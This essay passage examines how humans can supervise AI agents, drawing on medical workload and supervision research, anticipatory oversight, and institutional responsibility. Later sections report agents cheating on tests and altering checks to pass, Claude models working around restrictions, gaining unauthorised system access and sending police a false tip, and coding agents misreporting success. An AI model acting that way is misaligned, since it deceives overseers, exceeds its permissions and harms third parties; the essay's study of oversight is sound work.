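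A 10% sample protects few individual patients. If it were random, it would contain about 10 of every 100 abnormal smears that the screener missed. *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day* (Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2010) cites an estimate that rescreening detects 30% of missed cases, so the second reader would catch about three of the 100. The sample is more useful for measuring the screener, but even that takes a large number of slides. Suppose someone reads 12,000 slides in six months and misses five abnormal ones per thousand, as in an example the CDC uses. At the same detection rate, a random 10% review would find about two of the 60 they missed.

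The limit itself is not well founded either. Ann Moriarty, a pathologist whom Paxton interviewed, said that the original numbers had no scientific backing. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories for their professional body, estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had the maximum as their personal limit, which means few supervisors were adjusting it to the individual. He had never known a laboratory to catch one of its own screeners going too fast. Moriarty still considered workload limits one of the main reasons that quality had improved since 1988. Some states are stricter. In August 2026, the Wadsworth Center's *Pathology Proposed Revisions* proposed a limit of 80 Pap smear slides a day for laboratories under New York's standards.

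The permitted speed then rose in 2003, when the Food and Drug Administration approved an automated system that picks out 22 fields of view on each slide for the screener to inspect, and allowed up to 200 slides a day with it. Elsheikh and colleagues tested what happens as screeners approach such speeds. Three screeners used the system at their usual pace for three weeks, went as fast as they felt was safe for the next three, and tried to meet a target about 15% higher for the last two. Other staff rescreened every slide.

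The screeners' average rose from 87 slides a day to 118, and their time per slide fell from 5.0 minutes to 3.7. They reported abnormal findings in 8.3% of cases, down from 10.4%. The share of abnormal cases they missed rose from 3.8% to 7.0%, although that increase could be due to chance (P = .08). Nobody had told them how to speed up, and two had worked with a timer. They said afterwards that they had stopped looking outside the fields the machine selected and had begun to ignore subtle signs that would normally have led them to examine the whole slide. They were lowering their standards at a workload little more than half the legal limit, but with only three screeners and no control group, the study cannot establish a safe speed.

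### Whether closer supervision prevents harm

Researchers have also tested how many anaesthetics one doctor can direct. Medicare permits one anaesthesiologist for every four operating rooms. *Influence of Supervision Ratios by Anesthesiologists on First-case Starts and Critical Portions* (Epstein and Dexter, 2012) used a year of records from 24 operating rooms at a Philadelphia hospital to identify the minutes when an anaesthesiologist needed to be with a patient, for example to supervise the start of an anaesthetic or to treat dangerously low oxygen. It then calculated how often there would have been too few anaesthesiologists to cover all those moments. This would have happened at least once on 35% of days with one anaesthesiologist for every two rooms, and on 99% of days with one for every three.

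Demands on a supervisor's attention conflict more often as cases are added. Suppose each case needs the supervisor a tenth of the time, at random. With two cases, both will need the supervisor at once 1% of the time. With four, at least two will do so about 5% of the time, and with ten, 26%. Conflicts are more frequent in real operations because many start together. Most of the lapses that Epstein and Dexter calculated came before 8 a.m. A hospital could avoid those early conflicts by staggering its first operations. Without them, one anaesthesiologist for every three rooms would have led to lapses on 14% of days, or 62% if the hospital also had to cover staff breaks.

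A lapse in this calculation does not mean that a patient was injured. Abouleish and Stead, two anaesthesiologists who replied to the study, pointed out that a case can wait until someone is free and that colleagues cover for one another. The calculation already allowed for that cover by assuming that any free anaesthesiologist could go to any room. The point about waiting is stronger, at least for a patient who is not yet asleep. It applies better to most agents than to most patients, provided that the agent stops until someone is free.

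*Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (Burns et al., 2022) compared outcomes for 578,815 matched patients who had major surgery, other than heart surgery, at 23 US hospitals. When the anaesthesiologist was covering one to two overlapping operations on average, 5.06% of patients died within 30 days or had a major complication. The figure was 5.25% for two to three operations and 5.75% for three to four. If the heavier workload caused the whole difference between the lowest and highest rates, it harmed about one extra patient in every 145. The study could not show that it did, because hospitals had not assigned workloads at random.

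Nurse anaesthetists object that the supervision rules are unnecessary. They train to give anaesthetics themselves, and they regard Medicare's seven duties as billing conditions with little bearing on safety. A separate federal rule requires a doctor to supervise them in hospitals, but since 2001 state governors have been able to opt out. Dulisse and Cromwell (2010), in *No Harm Found When Nurse Anesthetists Work Without Supervision by Physicians*, studied 14 states that had opted out and found no increase in deaths or complications among Medicare patients. The nurse anaesthetists' association paid for the study. Silber and colleagues (2000), in *Anesthesiologist Direction and Patient Outcomes*, had found about 2.5 more deaths per 1,000 Medicare patients in Pennsylvania when no anaesthesiologist directed the case. Both studies were observational, so differences between patients and hospitals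 may explain some of the results. Burns and colleagues compared busier supervisors with less busy ones, so their study does not settle whether supervision is necessary.

The best-designed study is a randomised trial on general medical wards. Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, had 22 senior doctors alternate between joining residents' daily rounds of patients already on the ward and staying away from those rounds but remaining available. The trial covered 1,259 patients over nine months. There were 91.1 medical errors per 1,000 patient-days with closer supervision and 107.6 without it. This difference could be due to chance, but the trial does not rule out a modest benefit. One drawback of closer supervision was that the most junior doctors spoke less when a senior doctor was present.

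Smaller studies have had similar results. At a Los Angeles hospital, *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* compared the usual five trainees per senior doctor with teams of two or three. The smaller teams rated their education and working lives more highly, but their patients did no better. However, the smaller teams had only 184 patients, so the study could have missed a real difference.

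Together, these studies support limiting how many high-risk cases a supervisor covers at once, but they give little reason to put a senior doctor beside a competent resident for routine work. They do not show that supervision brings a trainee's work up to the supervisor's standard. *Primary anesthesia provider characteristics and risk factors for intraoperative medication errors*, a study at a single hospital, found errors in 0.10% of cases, but the risk was markedly higher when a supervised trainee gave the anaesthetic than when a senior anaesthesiologist did.

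### What medicine asks of doctors who use AI

Medical regulators have mostly treated AI as a tool and held its user responsible. *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (Federation of State Medical Boards, 2024) advises boards that a doctor who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations, and should be able to give reasons for following or departing from them. The advice makes no exception for systems that outperform doctors, as one from Microsoft has on simulated cases.

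State laws have added duties to review AI's work and disclose its use. Texas's Senate Bill 1188, passed in 2025, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis to review all the records it creates, to a standard set by the state medical board, and to tell patients they use it. California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires health providers to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed them. An Illinois law passed in 2025 bars AI from making therapeutic decisions in mental health care without a licensed professional's review and approval.

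These laws do not specify how long a review should take or how many records one person may review in a day. A California clinic can drop the label from a message once a doctor has reviewed it, even if the doctor spent only ten seconds on it. The cytology rule was a response to this problem.

### Whether an agent can earn trust like a resident

Utah has tried something closer to residency. Under a plan that Politico reported in January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic would renew routine prescriptions, and doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine. After that, the AI would handle renewals in that class on its own.

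If a worker completes *n* independent jobs without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 250 renewals without a failure, that limit would be 1.2%. At the same confidence, it would take about 300 jobs without a failure to support a rate below 1%, and about 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1%.

On this measure, agents have an advantage over residents. A resident might need years to perform a procedure 3,000 times, and every early attempt is on a real patient. A firm can quickly run an agent on thousands of finished projects without putting anyone at risk, and it often knows how those projects turned out. Copies of one model also start with the same abilities, so what the firm learns about one copy largely applies to the others.

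But the calculation assumes that the worker stays the same and that future jobs resemble past ones. A resident who earns a supervisor's trust in March is the same person in September, usually more skilled. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. At that rate, a hospital would use seven models in the three years it takes to train a specialist in internal medicine. A new model may well be better on average, but it could fail in different ways, and what the supervisor learned about the old model's failures might no longer apply.

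Knowing who made an agent is a poor substitute for knowing its record. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on tasks across 25 test scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, while another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. A signer who had come to trust one Google model would have had no basis for trusting the other. These rates come from Gray Swan's own tests, and rates in ordinary office work may be quite different.

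Cheating also makes the record unreliable. Suppose an agent has to make a design pass an automated check and does so by altering the check. The pass counts as a success, and the signer relaxes supervision because of it. The 3/*n* calculation only works if somebody can tell real successes from false ones.

A supervisor who has seen a resident manage difficult cases can reasonably expect the easy ones to go well, but agents also mostly lack this consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86% when a model had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The questions were built from ones that some model had already got wrong, so these results probably overstate the problem for everyday work.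 People make slips on easy questions too, but a supervisor who watched one successful attempt would have overestimated how reliable these models were.

A resident can also call for help, and could lose a licence and a career by concealing a mistake. An agent has no licence or career to lose, and it may fill a gap with a guess without reporting any doubt. Surgeons know before an operation roughly where the critical portions will fall, but the critical portion of an agent's work may be a step that nobody thought to watch. The agent in the steel-frame example assumed a typical load at a step that looked routine.

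Graded supervision can still work for agents, but the trust has to be narrower than what a resident earns. It should cover one version of a model and one kind of task, and lapse when the supplier changes the model. The signer would stay closely involved in high-risk decisions, whatever the agent's record. Some of the finished work would always get a full second examination, as with negative smears, because otherwise the signer could not tell if the agent had got worse.

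The burden of this depends on how often models change. A firm that gives an agent 60 connection designs a month would need five months to collect 300 reviewed results, about as long as Anthropic took to replace Claude Fable 5. Testing each new model on old projects would be much quicker. It would show how the agent performs on the kinds of work the firm has done before, but the engineer would still have to supervise anything new as closely as a first-year resident is supervised.

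## The view that a supervisor should set the terms in advance and inspect afterwards

Graded supervision still requires the supervisor to be present at dangerous moments, and an agent may reach one overnight, without warning. On the third view, called anticipatory oversight, the signer should therefore do most of the supervising before the agent starts and after it finishes. The signer sets the agent's rules, its limits and the conditions under which it must ask a human, lets it work, then inspects what it did and revises the terms for the next job.

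Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) defend this approach in detail on philosophical grounds in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, and consider it compatible with the EU AI Act. They would keep reactive oversight but confine it mostly to moments the signer has chosen beforehand.

### Why monitoring is the weak point

The argument starts from supervisory control theory, the engineer Thomas Sheridan's account of what people do once a machine runs a process. The supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer the plan, monitors the machine as it works, intervenes if necessary, and learns from the result. Sheridan had physical systems in mind, such as a plant where a gauge shows whether the temperature is within its safe range, but few of an agent's steps can be checked against a reading like that.

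Baum and colleagues give the example of a research group leader who hands her correspondence to a secretary agent. The agent sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules or declines meetings and passes on whatever needs her attention. It handles dozens of items an hour. At 30 an hour, spending one minute on each would take her 20 hours of a 40-hour week. She delegates very little if she approves every item, but if she looks only at general patterns, she may notice a problem after it has done its harm. People also get worse at monitoring the longer they do it, because their attention drifts and they get used to anomalies. Baum and colleagues conclude that she should put her effort into planning and teaching beforehand and into learning afterwards.

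Managers have long worked this way with people. The management writer Peter Drucker held that a manager who delegates a complex task should set goals and constraints, let the subordinate do the work, and assess the result. But a subordinate has usually absorbed many of the organisation's priorities, and the manager can learn something by asking whether they see why the task matters. An agent might answer that question well and still act inconsistently with its answer an hour later. The supervisor therefore has to write down much of what a good employee would have picked up.

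### What the signer writes down

Baum and colleagues call these written terms a normative agenda and divide its content into four kinds. The table shows each kind for the secretary agent and for the agent that checks a steel frame.

| Part of the terms | Secretary agent | Steel-frame agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes: what to pursue, and what comes first | Keep correspondence moving, with students ahead of journalists | Check every connection against a named edition of the building code |
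| Boundaries: what the agent may and may not do | May decline meetings; may not send out unpublished manuscripts | May read the design file; may not edit it |
| Considerations: reasons to weigh where no rule settles the matter | Her duty to supervise students; her colleagues' trust | Leaving a connection unchecked is better than passing it wrongly |
| Escalation conditions: when to stop and ask | A request of an unfamiliar kind | Any load missing from the file |

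An escalation condition like the one for missing loads would have prevented the agent from assuming a typical value. Ordinary software can detect an empty field, so this condition need not depend on the agent's judgment. The condition "a request of an unfamiliar kind" does depend on the agent's judgment, and an agent that misjudges requests may also misjudge which are unfamiliar.

The considerations are there because individually reasonable decisions can add up to an unreasonable pattern. Suppose 100 people, 30 of them students, ask the research leader for meetings in a week, and the agent declines 40 requests, 24 of them from students. Each refusal has a good reason, since students tend to ask at short notice, when the slot has gone. But the agent has turned away 80% of the students and only 23% of everyone else. If the research leader read ten refusals at random, she might think all ten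 were sound. She would see the problem within a minute if she thought to count requests and refusals by type of sender.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge the obvious objection that nobody can foresee every case. For example, the research leader might let the agent decline unsolicited requests from the media, and then a long-standing collaborator writes to her as a journalist. However many exceptions she lists, another will turn up. Baum and colleagues want her to give the agent reasons as well as rules, test the terms in simulation, and revise them after each inspection.

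This answer has two weaknesses. A revision helps the next student but not the one who has already gone without supervision. The answer also depends on the agent recognising which reasons apply. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Kilov and others in which language models did well on neatly packaged ethical cases but struggled to pick out what mattered morally from a mass of other detail, which is closer to what real correspondence requires.

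Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, are more sceptical about limits set in advance. They use control theory to argue that such limits require a known system and enough feedback, and that nobody can design adequate ones if the context changes or the system's scope is open. Automatic flight guidance meets these conditions because aviation rules specify the altitudes, speeds and weather in which pilots may use it. An engineer could set comparable bounds for an agent that sizes steel connections under one code. It is hard to see what the bounds would be for an agent with free use of the internet.

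### Tracking and tracing

Baum and colleagues use work on meaningful human control to tell whether the signer's terms amount to control. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven reduced meaningful human control to two conditions.

The first is tracking, which requires the system's behaviour to change when the relevant human reasons change. If the research leader decides that students should come first and writes this into the terms, the agent should decline fewer students. If the agent behaves as before, she does not control it in this respect, even if she likes the results. A signer can test for tracking by changing one term, running the agent again on the same material and comparing the decisions. For example, an engineer could raise the specified load on a beam from 20 to 30 kilonewtons per metre and see whether the agent chooses a stronger beam.

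A system can track immediate reasons and miss broader ones. A self-driving car may brake, merge and give way correctly but still drive to save time when its owner cared most about arriving safely. Baum and colleagues call these broader reasons distal, and the written terms are mainly meant to make them available to the agent.

The second condition, tracing, requires that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it. This is weaker than what a person claims by signing the work. A developer who understood the agent might satisfy the tracing condition, but an engineer who seals a design has to understand the design personally.

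### Getting the agent to keep to the terms

An agent may also ignore what the signer has written. Baum and colleagues describe three ways to constrain it. Developers can train the model to respond to the right reasons, build restrictions into the agent's own software, or put barriers around it, such as a closed environment with no route to the internet. Barriers work even when the model is not inclined to comply.

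The signer then has to decide where the agent should stop for approval. That should depend on how much harm a step could do and how easily someone could undo it. Stopping the agent at every step would bring back the problem of monitoring and add approval fatigue. An agent can search a design file without asking. It can edit a draft if the software keeps the earlier version and records the change. It should ask before it sends drawings to a fabricator, who may start cutting steel the same day. For a routine email, which is hard to take back but rarely does much harm, a short delay before sending might be enough. A step can also become harder to reverse with time, as when other people start to build on a draft.

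In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) present a coding agent that asks for approval selectively. They first surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Thirteen worried about subtle bugs getting through review.

Hedwig separates hard constraints, such as a ban on changing files in a particular folder, from softer guidance, such as a preference for reusing existing code. The program that runs the model enforces the hard constraints whatever the model decides. A statistical classifier scores other actions using features such as the size of the change, how much else it could affect, and how often the developer has approved or refused similar actions. Depending on the score, the action goes ahead silently, goes ahead with a line in the summary,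 or waits for the developer.

Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small programming tasks involving 11 changes. They gave Hedwig a history of invented decisions by a cautious developer, and gave Claude Code the same preferences as written instructions. Another AI model judged that four of the changes needed a check-in. Hedwig stopped for all four and for two others. Claude Code stopped for two and made the other two without asking, although it had been instructed to have such changes reviewed. When the invented developer was permissive, no check-ins were needed, but Hedwig made four and Claude Code made none. Eleven changes are too few to estimate how often either tool fails, but the two misses show that an agent doesn't always follow written instructions.

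Hedwig asks less often about changes like those the developer has already approved. This may be a weakness, because a developer who approves changes without checking them would teach Hedwig to ask about fewer of them. Hedwig also records how carefully developers review changes, which might help, but a test with invented decisions could not show whether it does.

### Who answers when the terms fail

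Baum and colleagues distinguish four failures, according to where in the cycle something went wrong.

- In a specification failure, the terms were incomplete or unsuitable. The research leader never wrote down that students came first.
- In a translation failure, she wrote it down, but the system could not turn it into a form the agent could use.
- In a compliance failure, the system could use the terms, but the agent did not keep to them.
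- In an inspection failure, nobody compared what the agent did with what the terms required.

The signer is responsible for the first failure and usually for the last, the inspection failure. The agent's provider is responsible for the second and third, and for the inspection failure if its records were too poor to inspect.

Suppose the research leader wrote sensible terms, inspected the results and revised the terms, but the agent still exposed a colleague's confidential draft in a way nobody could have foreseen. If responsibility requires fault, no one is responsible. Baum et al. hold that the leader is still answerable, which means that the colleague can demand an explanation and she must give one. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify what she did nor show that blaming her would be unfair.

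The philosopher David Shoemaker would object that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid. Kiener replies that the supervisor had that opportunity earlier, when she could take precautions against this type of harm. The provider may also be fully answerable for the same harm, since one party's duty to explain does not reduce another's.

This is a reasonable account of what she owes her colleague, but a signer also states that they supervised the work, and someone could sincerely promise to answer for work they had never looked at. Baum and colleagues guard against this by requiring the signer to carry out the inspections and revisions in earnest. But they concede that the written terms, inspection records and revision history can create an illusion of control. A firm could produce all three as a formality, and an outsider would have trouble telling whether anyone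 had really supervised the work.

### What inspection found at Anthropic

Anthropic's recent inspection of its own models is a test of how well inspection works in practice. The company builds the models, keeps detailed records of what they do and employs specialists to study them, so few people who sign off on AI agents' work could expect to do better.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes several kinds of unintended action that its Claude models took on real websites and servers, some of them US government sites. The company judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that most of the behaviour was what Anthropic calls "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. In Baum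 and colleagues' terms, these look like compliance failures. They are also failures to escalate, because being unable to finish a task is an obvious reason to stop and ask.

In July, a model that Anthropic had told to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages sent a police department a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions were never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged these instructions "did not rule out form submissions". The specification was therefore at fault, although one could argue that a false statement to the police is destructive and that the model should have recognised this. Most people would have known not to send the tip even without a rule about forms. The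 instructions listed only boundaries, and the case shows why Baum and colleagues want considerations as well.

The model submitted the tip on 18 July, but it went to spam and never reached investigators. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police the following week. The police called the delay "unacceptable". They had the strongest claim to an explanation, but they could not have asked for one until Anthropic told them, because they did not know anything had happened.

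Part of the delay may come from the order in which Anthropic searched. It had begun reviewing transcripts, the records of what its models did, in July. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the company looked first for incidents as serious as some earlier security breaches, and only then for milder ones. That order is sensible, but it means a lesser harm can go unnoticed for weeks during an inspection. Rijo also notes that Anthropic did not publish how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed or how often the behaviour occurred. Without those figures, outsiders cannot judge how much the inspection missed.

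The earlier breaches show how large such a search can become. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. An AI-assisted scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three of them. The fourth, from January, was in a set of transcripts that the scan missed and Anthropic came across in August while preparing material for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million it flagged. This found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. A person spending one minute on each flagged transcript would have needed about 77 working years to read them all.

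Inspection on this scale therefore means using one AI system to inspect another, and if both are versions of Claude, they may share blind spots. Manheim and Homewood make the related point that auditing logs works only if the audit can identify what happened. A second reader can correct the first reader's slips but won't help if neither understands what to look for.

The inspector also cannot rely on the agent's own account. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. A signer who oversaw 50 such sessions a week could expect about one such false report a week, and would have to look at the work itself to find it.

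In response to what it found, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This follows the cycle of inspection and revision that Baum and colleagues recommend. It also fits their more demanding conclusion that people should postpone using an agent they cannot properly oversee. But the inspection came too late to stop the tip, since only terms and barriers already in place can prevent harm from an action that takes effect at once.

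### Whether this would count as direct control

A design does nothing until someone issues it, so an engineer who inspects an agent's drawings before sealing them can still correct or reject them. Anticipatory oversight is therefore better suited to work that takes effect only once someone signs it than to an agent that sends messages or changes live systems.

Setting terms in advance and inspecting afterwards can amount to "direct control and personal supervision", depending on what the terms cover. Manheim and Homewood define control as operational measures taken before or during a system's work, and count review afterwards as oversight. By that definition, limits that software enforces are a form of control even though the engineer is absent when they take effect. Florida's rule could also be met this way, because an engineer whose terms specify the loads, the design standard, the materials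 and the method of analysis has already made most of the decisions the rule reserves for engineers. The terms can also require agents to refer other decisions to the engineer in time for the engineer to make them.

This view has difficulty with decisions that nobody foresaw. If an agent meets a soil condition that the terms do not mention and picks a foundation type without asking, it has made an engineering decision. Even if the engineer finds that decision at inspection and agrees with it, this would still be review after the fact under NSPE's position. The Missouri court in *Bird* might have accepted it if the engineer had worked through the design thoroughly. A board could more easily accept anticipatory oversight for routine work, where an engineer can list nearly all the decisions in advance, than for an unusual structure.

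Anticipatory oversight answers the question of direction better than it answers the other four, and it gives the signer real power to stop work that has not yet gone out. It also provides for review, but inspecting for patterns is not enough for a bridge, where one bad connection among a thousand can be fatal, so the signer has to examine the critical connections individually. It may not ensure understanding, because an engineer could grasp the problem thoroughly enough to write good terms and still be unable to explain why the agent's solution has the form it does.

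The question about time remains open. Baum and colleagues say that the signer's organisation must treat the time and attention this work requires as non-negotiable. An engineer whose firm allows one hour to inspect a week of an agent's work cannot make up for the lack of time by writing better terms.

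## The view that no single supervisor can hold the role, so institutions must

A signer's employer usually decides how much time a review gets, and the agent's developer decides what records the agent keeps, but neither signs the drawings. Supporters of the fourth view therefore argue that rules should place most of the responsibility on the organisations that build and use agents, rather than on the signer. They still want people to check the work, but they argue that one person's check cannot be the main safeguard.

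### How an oversight rule can backfire

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on algorithms that help officials make decisions, for example by predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress that officials must be free to depart from the algorithm, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green's case against all three kinds has four steps:

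1. The policies rely on a person to catch and correct the algorithm's errors.
2. Most research finds that people cannot do this reliably.
3. The person's presence still makes the system look safe, so agencies adopt algorithms that they should have improved or rejected.
4. When the algorithm does harm, the blame falls on the person who was supposed to catch the error, and the people who built and chose the algorithm escape it.

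Much of the evidence for the second step comes from experiments on automation bias, but Green also cites real-world cases. London police using live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. When US judges override risk scores, they frequently do so to detain people the algorithm would have released. However, staff using a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, managed to override many of its errors.

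Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight require that the official has authority to override the algorithm, understands how it works and weighs all the relevant information. These requirements resemble the questions about power, understanding and review that apply to any signature. Green doubts that the requirements help much, because judges already have authority to override the algorithm, explanations can make people trust a wrong answer more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

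Blame shifted this way in Detroit, where police arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detective should have checked the match, but the department's leaders had chosen to give detectives a source that was almost always wrong.

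Green traces the problem to a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge on the "ironies of automation". An organisation automates a task because the machine does it better than its staff, then asks the same staff to supervise the machine. Bainbridge called this supervision an impossible task, and Green adds that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one's own.

That is plausible for a prediction about a defendant, because nobody can know at the time whether it is right. It is less plausible for work that is easier to check than to do. An engineer can check the bending moments in a beam in a minute without solving the whole frame. Green's argument therefore applies less to an agent's arithmetic than to its choice of loads or design standard, which no quick calculation can confirm.

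### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who is blamed for a system's failure without having had the power to prevent it. Blaming that person protects the system's reputation.

Elish opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber test car hit on 18 March 2018 as she crossed a road with her bicycle in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a safety driver at the wheel to take over in an emergency. According to Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019), the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not identify her as a pedestrian. Fortune (2018) reported that the system determined that emergency braking was needed 1.3 seconds before impact. To avoid erratic behaviour, Uber had disabled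 the built-in automatic emergency braking while the car drove itself. Uber relied on the driver to intervene but had not designed the system to alert her.

The driver was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019) reported that Arizona prosecutors had already said Uber was not criminally liable. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

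She fits Elish's concept only in part. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react, so she had some power to prevent the death. But Uber had given her a job in which her attention was likely to lapse, switched off a safeguard that did not depend on her attention, and failed to make sure its drivers were watching the road. Her conviction did not correct any of these failures. The NTSB's chair called the crash "the last link in a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first.

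The operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant are a clearer example. During the 1979 accident, they shut off pumps that would have helped cool the reactor, because they thought it had too much water. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also ignored repeated trouble with the filters whose blockage started the accident. Newspapers and official reports still stressed human error.

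The questions about direction, review, understanding, power and time help to separate a negligent signer from a moral crumple zone. Gillum, the engineer who sealed the Hyatt drawings, could have reviewed the sheet he sealed but did not. The operators in Pennsylvania had the authority to act but lacked the information to act well. An engineer with one hour to inspect a week of an agent's work may have the authority and knowledge but lacks the time. Unlike the operators, the engineer can usually decline to sign.

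### What the user of an agent cannot supply alone

Passi and Singh extend the argument to agents, and fear that people who use them will become "liability sponges". In one of their examples, researchers asked a system of five cooperating agents a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The answer was two city names, but to produce it the agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read.

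A user could check those two names on a map and ignore the messages, but checking the answer is not always enough. In the laboratory where Passi and Singh did their fieldwork, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly's speeds happened to be close to the group's average, so the result fell within the permitted margin. The scientists found the fault only when they reviewed the agent's steps. With a different group of flies, the same shortcut could have given a wrong result.

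The scientists could find this silent defect because they had a record of the steps and the time to study it. A user working alone can provide neither. Passi and Singh therefore divide the work of enabling oversight between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders should, for example, let a user click on part of an output to see the steps behind it. Deployers should secure access to the records and the right to an independent review before they adopt an agent. They should also specify who can halt it or revoke its credentials, and count oversight as part of the job. Passi and Singh observe that builders have so far put more effort into ways to intervene, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of an agent's actions.

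In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, compares people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. He says people start out doing a good job, then an okay one, "and pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". Amazon sells services for running agents and would benefit if customers required fewer approvals, but the decline he describes is consistent with research on automation bias.

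Brandwine's alternative still makes a named person responsible. Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, and logs record which employee it acted for. If an agent's script causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is responsible, even if they never approved the script. This stops people from using an approval to avoid responsibility, but it could produce another moral crumple zone if the employee had no say in how the agent was built or what it could access.

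Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automation wears down the attention and skill that supervision needs. They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often train and evaluate AI systems on signs of users' approval, and a tired user approves whatever reads smoothly. Training may therefore reward agents for summaries that are easy to approve, which makes careful review even less likely. The paper presents this as a risk and does not measure how often it happens.

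Developers and employers would again have to carry out their remedies. A developer could have the agent ask for the user's own view before it shows a recommendation, or group related actions so that the user can judge them together. An employer could limit how long people review, rotate them between tasks, and plant known errors in the agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may learn to pass these checks without reviewing any better.

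They also want to separate the people who approve an agent's output from those who benefit from it. That would change engineering practice, since an engineer who uses an agent to save time usually seals the result as well.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise while the work is still under way. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study how people supervise them.

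### Duties for the builder and the employer

Green would require evidence before a system goes into use. A government agency would have to justify the algorithm in writing and show that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. A private firm could apply a similar test to an agent. Suppose the firm plants 50 serious errors in a batch of designs and its reviewers find 30. The reviewers may miss about 40% of such errors, so the firm should not rely on their signatures to make the agent safe.

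The EU AI Act already divides oversight duties between two parties, though only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 14* requires the provider, who develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it in use. *Article 26* requires the deployer, who uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A company that had an untrained employee approve such a system's outputs would be in breach even if the employee never missed an error.

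Under Article 14, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, a deployer may not act on a biometric identification, such as a face match, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But EU or national law can lift this requirement for police and border authorities where it is deemed disproportionate, so the exception could cover a case like the Detroit arrest.

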